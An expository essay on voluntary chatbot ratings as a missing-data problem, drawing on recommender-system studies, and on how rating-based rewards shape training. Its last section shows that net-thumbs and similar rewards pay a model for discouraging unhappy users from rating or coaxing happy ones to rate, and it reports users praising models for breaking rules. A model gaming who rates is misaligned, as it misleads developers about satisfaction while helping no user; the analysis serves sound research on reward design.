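# Voluntary User Ratings, Missing Data and Incentives to Influence Who Rates

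## Voluntary ratings and the kinds of missing data

Most chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, and some offer stars or a heart. A user who taps one leaves a rating, an explicit judgement given by choice. Developers treat ratings as a measure of how happy people are with a product, and several companies also use them to train the next version of its model.

Very few users leave ratings, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google runs for its own programmers. The 372 people in the sample had about 6,300 conversations and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of them (2%). They rated 0.6% of individual exchanges. Rates can be even lower in consumer products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages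 from Meta's chatbot receive a heart.

The remaining conversations are unrated, but the people in them had opinions too. Satisfaction means the judgement a user would report if everyone had to answer, so nobody observes it for an unrated conversation. It is an opinion, not a measure of accuracy. Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be content with a plausible answer that contains a subtle mistake. A developer would like to know how satisfied all users are but has ratings from only a few volunteers. Statisticians call this a missing-data problem and have a theory of when it does harm.

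### From a view to a rating

Before a rating reaches a log, the user forms a view of the response, decides whether to express it, and chooses what to express. Different causes can affect the last two steps, even though the user completes both with a single tap. Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, modelled them separately for product ratings, as incidence (whether a person contributes) and evaluation (what the person contributes), and found influences on both. The same distinction applies to chatbots. An irritated user may close the window without rating the response, and a user in a good mood may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer.

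The interface limits what users can express through ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they worked in May 2023. Users could rate a response thumbs up or thumbs down and add a written comment. If they asked for a second attempt, they could also mark it as better, worse or the same. They could not change a rating later. Because users had to prompt the system before they could rate anything, people who didn't use ChatGPT could not give feedback this way. Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 users, who were young, unusually interested in AI and not a random sample. Among 78 respondents who had not used the buttons, about a third did not know the option existed, so their missing ratings did not reflect an opinion of any response.

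A missing rating is hard to interpret even when users know about the rating buttons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem for weaker signals, such as copying a response. It models the logged signal as the product of a hidden preference (1 or 0) and an action (1 or 0), so a copy appears in the log only when the user liked the response and also acted. Someone who copies good answers to factual questions may enjoy an open-ended chat just as much and copy nothing, so a missing copy does not mean the user disliked the response.

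Copying text is not a rating, because users don't do it to judge the text. A heart is a rating because the user gives it deliberately, although Han and colleagues classify hearts as "implicit" feedback. But a heart button on its own is one-sided, like copying. It has no opposite, so a missing heart may come from a displeased user or from a pleased one who did not bother to click. Offering both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons makes each rating more informative, but a missing rating is still as uninformative as a missing heart.

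For a given conversation, let Y be 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user rates and 0 if not. The rating propensity is the probability that R = 1 for a given user and conversation. The developer always sees R, but learns about Y only when R = 1.

### How ratings reach training

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its way of choosing responses. Each response receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. User feedback can supply the reward directly or through a second model. A company can also use the feedback to choose which of two finished versions to keep.

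Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published a simple example of the direct method. Its editor predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In the simplified scheme that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion when p exceeds 25% and nothing when p is lower, without anyone having to write that threshold in as a rule.

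Acceptances differ from voluntary ratings because this scheme counts every suggestion shown on the screen as either accepted or rejected. To do the same with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a developer would have to choose a number for cases where the user gives no rating.

The direct method also needs a steady supply of reactions to the current policy. Cursor later extended the method to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

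Developers can train a reward model on past feedback to score new responses, then use its scores as the reward instead of waiting for live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a loop in which the policy generates completions to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to maximise the expected score. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

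Han and colleagues built such a model from hearts. They collected a million responses from live traffic, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. They then trained a language model on this set to estimate the probability that a response will get a heart, and used the estimate as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the notation above, the target is the probability that both Y = 1 and R = 1. A response can therefore score well because it pleases more people or because it prompts more of the people it pleases to tap the heart.

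In a live comparison, or A/B test, a company assigns users at random to different finished versions and compares the results. Before a launch, OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Meta's team compared three versions at once, with at least a million prompts for each. An A/B test does not itself adjust the policy, but a company that always keeps the better-rated version is still selecting on ratings. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, but the two groups of raters may still differ, because the version a person talks to may affect whether that person rates.

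Companies can combine these methods. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals and ran an A/B test before release. It did not say whether it used the ratings directly as rewards or trained a reward model on them.

### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) is the founding work on when an analyst can ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. It gives its answer in terms of data that are "missing at random" and "observed at random". The classification now in general use has three categories, which differ in what the probability of being missing depends on. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, by van Buuren, credits these categories to Rubin. Let X stand for everything the company has recorded about a conversation, such as the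 device, language, length and time of day.

Ratings are **missing completely at random** if every conversation has the same chance of lacking one:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1)

Suppose every user of a chatbot answered a satisfaction question, and a faulty server then lost nine in ten of the answers at random. The remaining answers would still be a random sample of users, so the company's estimate of average satisfaction would be less precise but still unbiased.

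Ratings are **missing at random** if the chance depends only on what is on record:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the missing ratings can follow a strong pattern. Suppose a chatbot displays its thumbs on computers but hides them behind a long press on phones. Computer users rate 10% of conversations and phone users rate 2%, whatever they think of the response. Each device has 500 conversations, and 80% of computer users and 60% of phone users are satisfied. Computers then yield 50 ratings, 40 of them positive, and phones yield 10, 6 of them positive. Together, 46 of the 60 ratings are positive, or 77%, while true satisfaction is 70%. Because the company knows which device each person used, it can average the 80% and 60% rates, weighted by the number of conversations on each device, and recover the 70%.

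Ratings are **missing not at random** if the chance that a rating is missing still depends on Y after accounting for X. Suppose two people with the same phone ask the same kind of question on the same evening. One gets a useless answer and taps thumbs-down, while the other gets what she wanted and leaves no rating. Splitting the data by device doesn't correct this imbalance, because it exists among users of the same device.

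Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, write the joint probability of opinions and gaps as a product of two models. A data model generates the complete set of opinions, and a missing-data model then selects which of them stay hidden. To fit the data model to an incomplete log, an analyst sums over all the values that the hidden opinions might have had. If the gaps are missing at random, the missing-data model gives the same probability for all those values, so it factors out of the sum and the analyst can ignore it. If they are not, the missing-data model stays inside the sum, and an analyst who leaves it out maximises the wrong likelihood and gets biased estimates.

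A finer distinction matters mainly for reading the statistical literature. In *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, Mealli and Rubin (2015) distinguish a particular data set that happens to be missing at random from a process that always produces such data. They add that neither condition is, in general, a statement about conditional independence. The equation for missing at random given above is such a statement, and it matches the stricter "always" condition in the simple case considered here, where X is recorded for every conversation and only Y can be missing.

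### Who sees what, who is still there and who rates

Much of the research on missing ratings comes from recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products, and its vocabulary needs some care. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, reviewed more than 180 papers and found that different authors use "selection bias" for different things. For a chatbot it helps to break up the probability that an opinion ends up in the data:

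P(still a user) × P(sees the response, if still a user) × P(rates it, if seen)

Each factor is a separate filter, and each can favour happy or unhappy people.

Recommender research often treats seeing an item and rating it as the same event. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) names both the system and its users as sources of selection, but defines "propensity" as the probability that a rating is observed. Its example is a service whose users choose which films they "watch and rate", as if that were one act. Later papers also merge the two. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) defines an indicator for whether a user rated an item and later calls the same cases "exposed" events. *PUID* (Li, 2026) labels the equivalent variable "exposure". The survey by Chen and colleagues is more careful and lists exposure bias separately from the bias that arises when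 users choose what to rate.

Merging the kinds of missing data makes some sense for films. The analyst wants to predict what every user would think of every film, including those the user has never seen, so a missing rating is a problem whatever its cause. The merger also means that findings about recommenders need some thought before they are applied to chatbots. Marlin and colleagues compared the ratings that listeners of an internet radio service had volunteered with ratings of randomly chosen songs, and the volunteered ratings were far higher. But listeners could also steer their stations towards music they liked, so the gap reflects both what the stations played and which songs people chose to rate.

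A chatbot developer usually wants to know only what people thought of the responses they got. The user asked for the response and has normally seen it, so the middle factor is close to 1 and whether a rating is missing depends mostly on the user's decision to rate. Some people do close the window before the text has finished, and someone who leaves a coding agent to run on its own may never look at most of what it wrote. Still, a chatbot user's rating propensity mainly reflects willingness to rate, so it would be a mistake to reuse a recommender study's estimate for seeing and rating combined.

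People who give up on a product hold no more conversations, so they drop out of both the ratings and the pool of unrated conversations. At Google, Nam and colleagues scored the tone of programmers' messages over four weeks and checked who used the assistant again in the following four. Those who did not return had been somewhat more negative. The correlation was weak (0.15), and people abandon tools for many reasons, so this is only a hint that dissatisfied users leave. If the least happy users do leave, average satisfaction per conversation can rise without any improvement in the product, and even a perfect record of every current user's opinion would not correct for that.

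### A thousand conversations

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user and 300 do not. Exactly 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users rate the conversation. Everyone who rates is honest, so satisfied users give 14 thumbs-up and dissatisfied users give 18 thumbs-down.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
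| Rating propensity | 2% | 6% | 3.2% |
| Ratings | 14 thumbs-up | 18 thumbs-down | 32 |
| Unrated conversations | 686 | 282 | 968 |

Based on the ratings alone, 14 thumbs-up out of 32, satisfaction would appear to be 44%, when it is actually 70%. The overall rating rate of 3.2% is a little above the 2% of conversations rated in the Google logs, so if anything the example overstates how many people rate.

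The odds of a thumbs-up among the ratings equal the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of the two propensities. True odds of 7 to 3, multiplied by 2%/6%, give 7 to 9, which is the 14 to 18 in the table. Because only the ratio matters, persuading everyone to rate ten times as often, at 20% and 60%, would give the company 320 ratings, but 44% of them would still be thumbs-up. With a thousand times more conversations, the company would have 14,000 thumbs-up and 18,000 thumbs-down, and its estimate would be more precise but no closer to the true 70%.

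The example assumes that unhappy users are more likely to rate, but the evidence on who rates varies by product. If the two groups' propensities to rate were swapped, the same 1,000 conversations would produce 42 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, and the company would estimate satisfaction at 88%.

Whether these ratings are missing not at random depends on what the company has recorded. If something in the log fully explained the threefold difference, as with the phones and computers, the company could correct for it. In this example, the difference comes from the users' own satisfaction, so the company cannot detect the error from the counts. Suppose instead that only 200 of the 1,000 users had been satisfied, and that they rated 7% of the time while the 800 dissatisfied users rated 2.25% of the time. The log would contain the same 14 thumbs-up, 18 thumbs-down and 968 unrated conversations.

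## Who rates, in what mood and at what moment

The log in the last example could have come from 700 satisfied users who seldom rate or from 200 who rate more often. To find out which, we need to know what people think of things they did not choose to rate. Researchers from Yahoo and the University of Toronto collected such opinions from users of an internet radio service in 2006, and their data set is now the most commonly used in research on missing ratings.

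### Chosen songs and assigned songs

The service, LaunchCast, played each listener a continuous stream of songs. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played later. Marlin and colleagues recruited US listeners through a link in the player, and 35,786 people contributed data. Participants answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs that the researchers had drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Participants could play a thirty-second clip of each song before rating it. The researchers also looked up the ratings these participants had given pool songs during ordinary listening. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs from the pool in this way.

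High ratings were much rarer for the assigned songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. Marlin and colleagues published the two distributions as charts. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu et al., 2023) uses a public version of the data and counts four and five stars as positive and anything lower as negative. By that definition, about 40% of the 311,704 volunteered ratings were positive, compared with about 9% of the 54,000 ratings of assigned songs.

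Those percentages compare different groups of people. Marlin's doctoral thesis explains that the public file of volunteered ratings covers 15,400 listeners, 10,000 of whom did not take part in the study. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,361 people who appear in both files and had volunteered at least 20 ratings. When these people chose what to rate, they gave one star most often and five stars second most often. When they rated assigned songs, ratings became less common with each additional star, and very few were high.

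People don't seem to judge songs more harshly in a survey than while listening at home, at least for songs they had already chosen to rate. Marlin and colleagues checked this using about 1,700 cases in which the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well.

The gap also appears within individual songs. For each song, the researchers measured the difference between the distributions of volunteered and assigned ratings using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The median was 0.875 bits, and for a song with that divergence, the charts of the two distributions have visibly different shapes. So the overall gap can't come only from volunteers choosing to rate songs that everybody likes.

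Marlin and colleagues base their case that the ratings were missing not at random partly on what the listeners said about their own habits. They do not treat the different distributions as proof. A richer model of listeners and songs might explain some of the difference from recorded information.

### When listeners say they rate

The questionnaire asked how often people rate a song they hate, don't like, feel neutral about, like or love.

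| How often they rate it | Hate | Don't like | Neutral | Like | Love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 77.6% | 64.2% | 36.5% | 72.6% | 93.9% |
| Often | 12.5% | 22.5% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 5.5% |
| Infrequently, very infrequently or never | 10.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Most people reported rating the songs they loved and, a little less reliably, the songs they hated. They were much less likely to rate songs they felt indifferent about. When asked directly, 65% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it.

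The neutral column also shows that over a third of listeners rate neutral songs very often, while another third rarely or never do. Ratings from the first group give a fairly complete record of each listener's tastes, but those from the second mainly cover songs the listener loves or dislikes. When the ratings are pooled, there is no way to tell which group they came from.

In *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) attribute the dip in the middle of the rating distribution to listeners' reasons for rating. Rating songs was the only way to control what LaunchCast played. Someone who loved a song could rate it to hear it more often, and someone who hated it could rate it to hear it less. Listeners had no such reason to rate a song they felt neutral about.

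The assigned songs also allow an estimate of rating propensity at each level of opinion. The calculation in the original study divides one share by another:

P(R = 1 | v stars) = P(R = 1 and v stars) / P(v stars)

Marlin and colleagues estimated the chance that a listener had rated a song she would give v stars. They divided the share of all listener–song pairs with a volunteered rating of v stars by the share of assigned songs that received v stars. Using 400 participants set aside for the purpose, they got 1.4% for one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A listener was about sixteen times as likely to have rated a song she would give five stars as one she would give one star.

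One star was still the most common volunteered rating because people disliked most of the songs. Suppose a listener would give one star to 600 of the 1,000 songs and five stars to 30. At the estimated rates, she would volunteer about eight one-star ratings and seven five-star ratings. Anyone who saw only those fifteen ratings might conclude that she loves and hates songs in roughly equal numbers.

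The estimates also don't match the questionnaire very well. Listeners said they rate songs they hate (78% "very often") nearly as readily as songs they love (94%). "Very often" is not a probability, and people misjudge their own habits, but those answers are hard to reconcile with the sixteenfold difference between the estimates of 1.4% and 22.5%. These estimates combine the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it, and listeners had already steered their stations away from music they disliked, so most of the difference probably arises before anyone decides whether to rate.

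For chatbots, the study's questionnaire is more useful than its sixteenfold ratio, which applies mostly to radio. The responses suggest that people rate when they have a strong opinion, positive or negative, and not when they are indifferent.

The study also provides little evidence about listeners who never rated anything. Assigning songs at random removed the participants' choice of what to rate, but they had chosen to join, and the main analysis left out anyone with fewer than ten earlier ratings.

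### Popular films and extreme reviews

The evidence from films is weaker because nobody in the main studies assigned films to people at random. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) uses two collections of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, and one from Netflix. The Netflix collection has 100 million ratings of 17,800 films from 480,000 people. In all three collections, films with more ratings tended to have higher average ratings.

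A line relating films' average ratings to the natural logarithm of their number of ratings had a slope of 0.36 in the smaller MovieLens collection, 0.16 in the larger one and 0.09 at Netflix. The fit gave more weight to heavily rated films because their averages are more precise. The slope was steeper in random groups of 100 users, with a median of 0.27 for the larger MovieLens collection and 0.15 for Netflix. At a slope of 0.25, a film with twice as many ratings as another would be expected to average 0.25 × ln 2, or about 0.17, stars higher.

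The comparison is between films, though, not between viewers who rate and viewers who don't. Good films attract bigger audiences, so the same pattern would appear if every viewer rated every film they saw. Vernade and Cappé say the association does not imply a direct causal link.

It is still reasonable to expect films and songs to differ. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020) summarises earlier findings that people usually watch and rate films they like, whereas they rate songs they like or dislike and skip the ones they feel neutral about. People choose their films and mostly avoid the ones they expect to hate, but a radio station plays songs they didn't ask for.

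Moderate opinions are also scarce in written reviews. *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity to Engage in Post-Purchase Online Word-of-Mouth* uses 63,889 ratings that visitors to Yahoo's film site gave on a five-point scale. Almost half of the ratings were the top score, 18% were the bottom score and only about 30% were in between. Professional critics' grades for the films looked more like a bell curve, leaning slightly towards high grades. Critics review films as part of their job, so they cover dull films too. But their tastes also differ from the public's, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

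Marketing researchers often describe the usual shape of online reviews as a J, with a small peak at one star and a tall one at five. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) recounts Hu and colleagues' explanation that customers with middling experiences seldom write reviews, which produces the two peaks, and that people mostly buy things they expect to like, which makes the upper peak taller. Only the first cause concerns the decision to rate, while the second is closer to what happened on LaunchCast, where people rarely heard the songs they would have rated badly.

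A shortage of moderate reviews can distort the apparent shares of delighted and angry customers more than it distorts the average rating. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 customers are delighted, 600 think the product is fine and 100 are angry. If 10% of the delighted and angry customers write reviews but only 2% of the rest do, the product gets 30 delighted reviews, 12 moderate ones and 10 angry ones. Delighted customers then write 58% of the reviews but make up only 30% of all customers, while angry customers write 19% and make up 10%. If the three groups give five, three and one stars, the average rises only from 3.4 to 3.8, because the extra five-star and one-star reviews partly cancel out.

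In some markets, low ratings are underrepresented. *Less Can Be More* (2023) cites a study of Airbnb by Meijerink and Schoenmakers, who found that guests were more likely to leave a review when the service had been good. Guests may find it awkward to criticise someone whose home they have just slept in. Users don't have a similar reason to avoid giving a chatbot a low rating, at least when they use it for debugging.

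### Complaints typed into the chat

Chatbot users can also react by typing "that's wrong" and carrying on. Such a message isn't a rating in the sense used here, because users usually send it to get a better answer, but it does show when people react without any button.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from a website where people compare anonymous models. The rest came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. The labels covered praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half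 the conversations, and their labels agreed substantially.

Feedback of this kind was common, and nearly all of it was negative. In the 34 WildChat conversations, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In the LMSYS conversations, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards.

These rates are too high to apply to chatbots in general. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had already found feedback in them. The WildChat sample was random but small, and every conversation in it had at least two user messages, which excluded people who left after the first answer, whether they were content or had given up. The definition of negative feedback is also broad. It includes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the person asking may be happy with the plot and simply want to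 improve it.

Still, users typed corrections far more often than they clicked a rating. Google's programmers and the users of Meta's chatbot rated fewer than one response in a hundred by clicking. The products and users differ, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. One explanation for the gap is that a typed correction can improve the next answer, while a thumbs-down usually changes nothing for the user. Marlin and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the neutral songs.

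Liu and colleagues also studied which prompts lead to praise. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback in both collections, then compared 1,000 user prompts that led to praise with 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests.

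The prompts that led to praise were, on average, the best written in WildChat and the worst written in the LMSYS collection. WildChat users may have been thanking the model for handling a concrete, difficult task. In the LMSYS collection, many of these prompts came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it.

The automatic labels behind these comparisons were poor. In the conversations that people had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini flagged contained feedback, and it found just 36% of the messages that did. Small differences between the groups may therefore be unreliable. The evidence from the rule-breaking prompts is more reliable because the researchers read them. These prompts also give reason to be cautious about thumbs-up ratings, since a user who praises a model to push it further could just as easily press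 a button.

Most people who complained were reacting to unsatisfactory answers, not to the model's refusal to answer. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the model's responses in the LMSYS collection and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common before complaints than before praise.

### Mood and moment

None of these studies recorded how people felt when they rated. Mood matters for the statistics because it can affect both what people think of a response and whether they rate it. Using a phone or a computer had the same two effects in the earlier example, but mood doesn't appear in any log.

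Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, half with calm users and half with irritable ones. Of the calm users, 80% are satisfied and 2% leave a rating. Of the irritable users, 60% are satisfied and 6% leave a rating. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The calm users leave 10 ratings, 8 of them positive, and the irritable users leave 30, 18 of them positive. In total, 26 of the 40 ratings (65%) are positive, although 70% of all users are satisfied.

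If the company knew everyone's mood, the ratings would be missing at random, and it could recover the 70% by weighting the groups. If it doesn't know their moods, the ratings are missing not at random. Dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones (4.7% against 3.7%) because more of them are irritable, even though nobody decided to rate because of the answer they would give.

Timing can also bias ratings by giving some users more chances to rate. Suppose every user has a 1% chance of rating any response, whatever they think of it. A satisfied user gets a good answer and leaves after one response, while a dissatisfied user rephrases, corrects and asks again, and sees five responses before giving up. The satisfied user has a 1% chance of leaving a rating, and the dissatisfied user has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of leaving at least one. If ratings are counted by conversation,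 dissatisfied users seem nearly five times as willing to rate, even though both groups are equally likely to rate any one response.

The example fits a work tool, where a long conversation can signal trouble. With a chatbot used for companionship, the long conversations may be the ones people enjoy, and the same arithmetic would then overrepresent happy users. A company could remove this effect by counting single responses or by asking one question per conversation, but it would still have to decide when to ask.

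The timing of a rating request affects both who answers and what they say. A programmer may be pleased with a piece of code when it appears and annoyed the next morning when it fails. Both judgements are honest, so a satisfaction figure needs to include when the ratings were given. Buttons under a response mostly collect the first judgement. A question sent the next day could collect the second, but only from people still willing to answer.

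The songs were an easier case because people's opinions of them stayed fairly steady between the radio and the survey, and because people can judge a song without testing whether it works.

### Why the bias changes direction

Marlin and colleagues doubted in 2011 that the LaunchCast pattern would hold everywhere. They expected some bias wherever users choose what to rate, but thought its form would depend on how each system is built, because that affects the incentive to rate good and bad items. The examples they collected varied. Ratings on EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix skewed high, and about 90% of those on YouTube were five stars.

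A different design can lead to more dislikes than likes. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) describes Piki, a music app that gives users incentives to rate songs according to their real tastes. Piki had collected about 500,000 ratings from 2,723 people, and 61% of the ratings were dislikes. The incentives may have contributed, but Piki also picked about a third of its songs at random, and people dislike most random songs. Jester, a joke recommender that Marlin also used in his thesis, required every new user to rate the same ten jokes, so users could not choose which of those ten to rate.

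Chatbots combine several of these situations. Someone whose code doesn't run has a reason to complain, particularly if she thinks somebody will read the complaint. Someone who got what he needed has already closed the window without rating. A person chatting for company may answer a warm goodbye with a heart, which became important when Meta used hearts in training. All three might use the same product on the same day, and the mix of people who rate would change whenever the company moved a rating button or attracted a new kind of user.

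For this reason, a correction worked out for one interface can make estimates worse in another. In the earlier table, the company received 14 thumbs-up and 18 thumbs-down, although 70% of its users were satisfied. If it had assumed, based on LaunchCast, that satisfied users were sixteen times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, it would have divided the odds of 14 to 18 by sixteen and concluded that fewer than 5% of its users were satisfied.

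## How the scoring of unrated conversations creates an incentive

A company that misjudges which users rate will get a wrong estimate of satisfaction. If it also trains a model on the ratings, the model's behaviour can change who rates, and training can make the error larger. A behaviour is incentivised if it would raise the reward, even if the model never learns it, so we can look for an incentive in the reward formula without training a model.

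### Three rewards and what raises them

Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, s the rating propensity of satisfied users and d the rating propensity of dissatisfied users. Assume again that everyone who rates is honest. Per conversation, the company can then expect qs thumbs-up and (1 − q)d thumbs-down, which it could turn into a reward in any of these ways:

| Reward | How it scores | Expected value |
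|---|---|---|
| Net thumbs | +1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down, 0 for an unrated conversation | qs − (1 − q)d |
| Thumbs-up only | 1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for anything else | qs |
| Positive share | thumbs-up divided by all ratings | qs / (qs + (1 − q)d) |

Shops also use the positive share. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) expresses a game's score on Steam, a video game store, as praise divided by the total of praise and complaints.

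All three rewards look reasonable because they rise with q, but they also rise with s, and net thumbs and the positive share rise when d falls. With thumbs-up only, the reward is the product of q and s, so a 10% increase in either raises it by 10%. With the positive share, s/d multiplies the true odds of satisfaction, so halving d has the same effect as doubling those odds.

The rewards respond differently when everyone becomes more willing to rate. If s and d both rise tenfold, the positive share stays the same and the thumbs-up-only reward rises tenfold. Net thumbs is also multiplied by ten, so a model with more praise than complaints would gain if more people rated, and a model with more complaints than praise would gain if fewer did.

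In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, s is 2% and d is 6%. The next table compares a real improvement with two changes that affect only who rates.

| | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Net thumbs | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 14 | 18 | −4 | 44% |
| Satisfaction raised to 80% | 800 | 16 | 12 | +4 | 57% |
| Dissatisfied users' propensity halved to 3% | 700 | 14 | 9 | +5 | 61% |
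| Satisfied users' propensity raised to 3% | 700 | 21 | 18 | +3 | 54% |

Raising satisfaction from 70% to 80% satisfies 100 more users. Halving the complaints helps nobody, since 300 users are still dissatisfied, but it raises the score more than the improvement in satisfaction does under both net thumbs and the positive share. Under thumbs-up only, getting more satisfied users to rate raises the score most. A model that satisfied all 1,000 users would receive 20 thumbs-up if 2% of them rated, one fewer than a model that satisfies 700 and gets 3% of them to rate.

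The ranking depends on the numbers. If satisfaction rose to 90%, there would be 18 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, and the real improvement would score highest by a wide margin under net thumbs and the positive share, but still not under thumbs-up only. A model can also do both. At 80% satisfaction, halving the complaints would still add 6 to net thumbs, compared with 9 at the original satisfaction level, so improving the product reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

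Satisfaction can only rise from 70% to 100%, but a 2% propensity to rate could in principle rise fiftyfold. The rarer ratings are, the more room there is to raise the reward by changing who gives them.

### Choosing a score for unrated conversations

Net thumbs gives every unrated conversation a score of 0, but the company could choose another number. If a thumbs-up scores 1, a thumbs-down −1 and an unrated conversation c, the expected reward is

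c + qs(1 − c) − (1 − q)d(1 + c)

When c is 0, this is net thumbs. When c is −1, an unrated conversation counts as badly as a complaint and the reward depends only on qs, so the model gains by prompting happy users to rate. When c is 1, an unrated conversation counts as well as praise and the reward depends only on (1 − q)d, so the model gains by keeping unhappy users from rating. Values in between leave some of both incentives, so changing c shifts the incentive between the two groups of users but doesn't remove it.

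The right score for an unrated conversation would be the average judgement of users who received the same kind of response and didn't rate it. Nobody knows that average, although the selection-corrected rewards discussed later are meant to approximate it.

How often Cursor suggests edits depends heavily on the score for showing nothing. If that score were −0.1 instead of 0 in the simplified scheme described earlier, the threshold for showing a suggestion would fall from 25% to 15%. Jackson and colleagues trained their model with a more elaborate version of this reward, and it made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Cursor wanted this result, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts a programmer even if she ignores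 it. Avoiding a complaint from a dissatisfied chatbot user has no similar benefit, because she is no better off for staying silent.

Some researchers distinguish the reward an agent earns from the reward it observes. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies "monitored" decision problems, in which the environment always produces a reward but a monitor may not show it. In one example, an agent can press a button to switch the monitor on, for a penalty. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal without pressing the button, because the agent earns the reward there even if it doesn't observe it. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a human supervisor leaves and the agent stops observing rewards, but its task stays the same. For a chatbot, user satisfaction corresponds to the environment's reward, and the rating corresponds to the observed reward.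 Net thumbs adds up only observed rewards, so the supervisor's absence would itself change the total.

### Discarding unrated conversations

If every score for an unrated conversation causes problems, the company might prefer to train only on rated conversations. In the most common kind of training, leaving out the unrated conversations implicitly gives them a score.

REINFORCE, a basic method that Lambert describes, adjusts the probability of each response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, b. The baseline is often roughly the average reward, so better-than-average responses become more likely and worse ones less likely. According to *Zero Collapse* (2026), a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates less variable. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount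 from every response's reward has no effect on the average update.

This only works if the baseline applies to every conversation. Let R be 1 if the user rates and 0 if not, as before, and let r be the score of the rating. If the company subtracts b from rated conversations and skips the rest, each conversation contributes R(r − b), and

R(r − b) = [Rr + (1 − R)b] − b

The part in brackets is a reward equal to the rating for rated conversations and b for unrated ones. The final −b is the same for every conversation, so it makes no difference on average. Skipping unrated conversations therefore has the same expected effect as scoring them at b.

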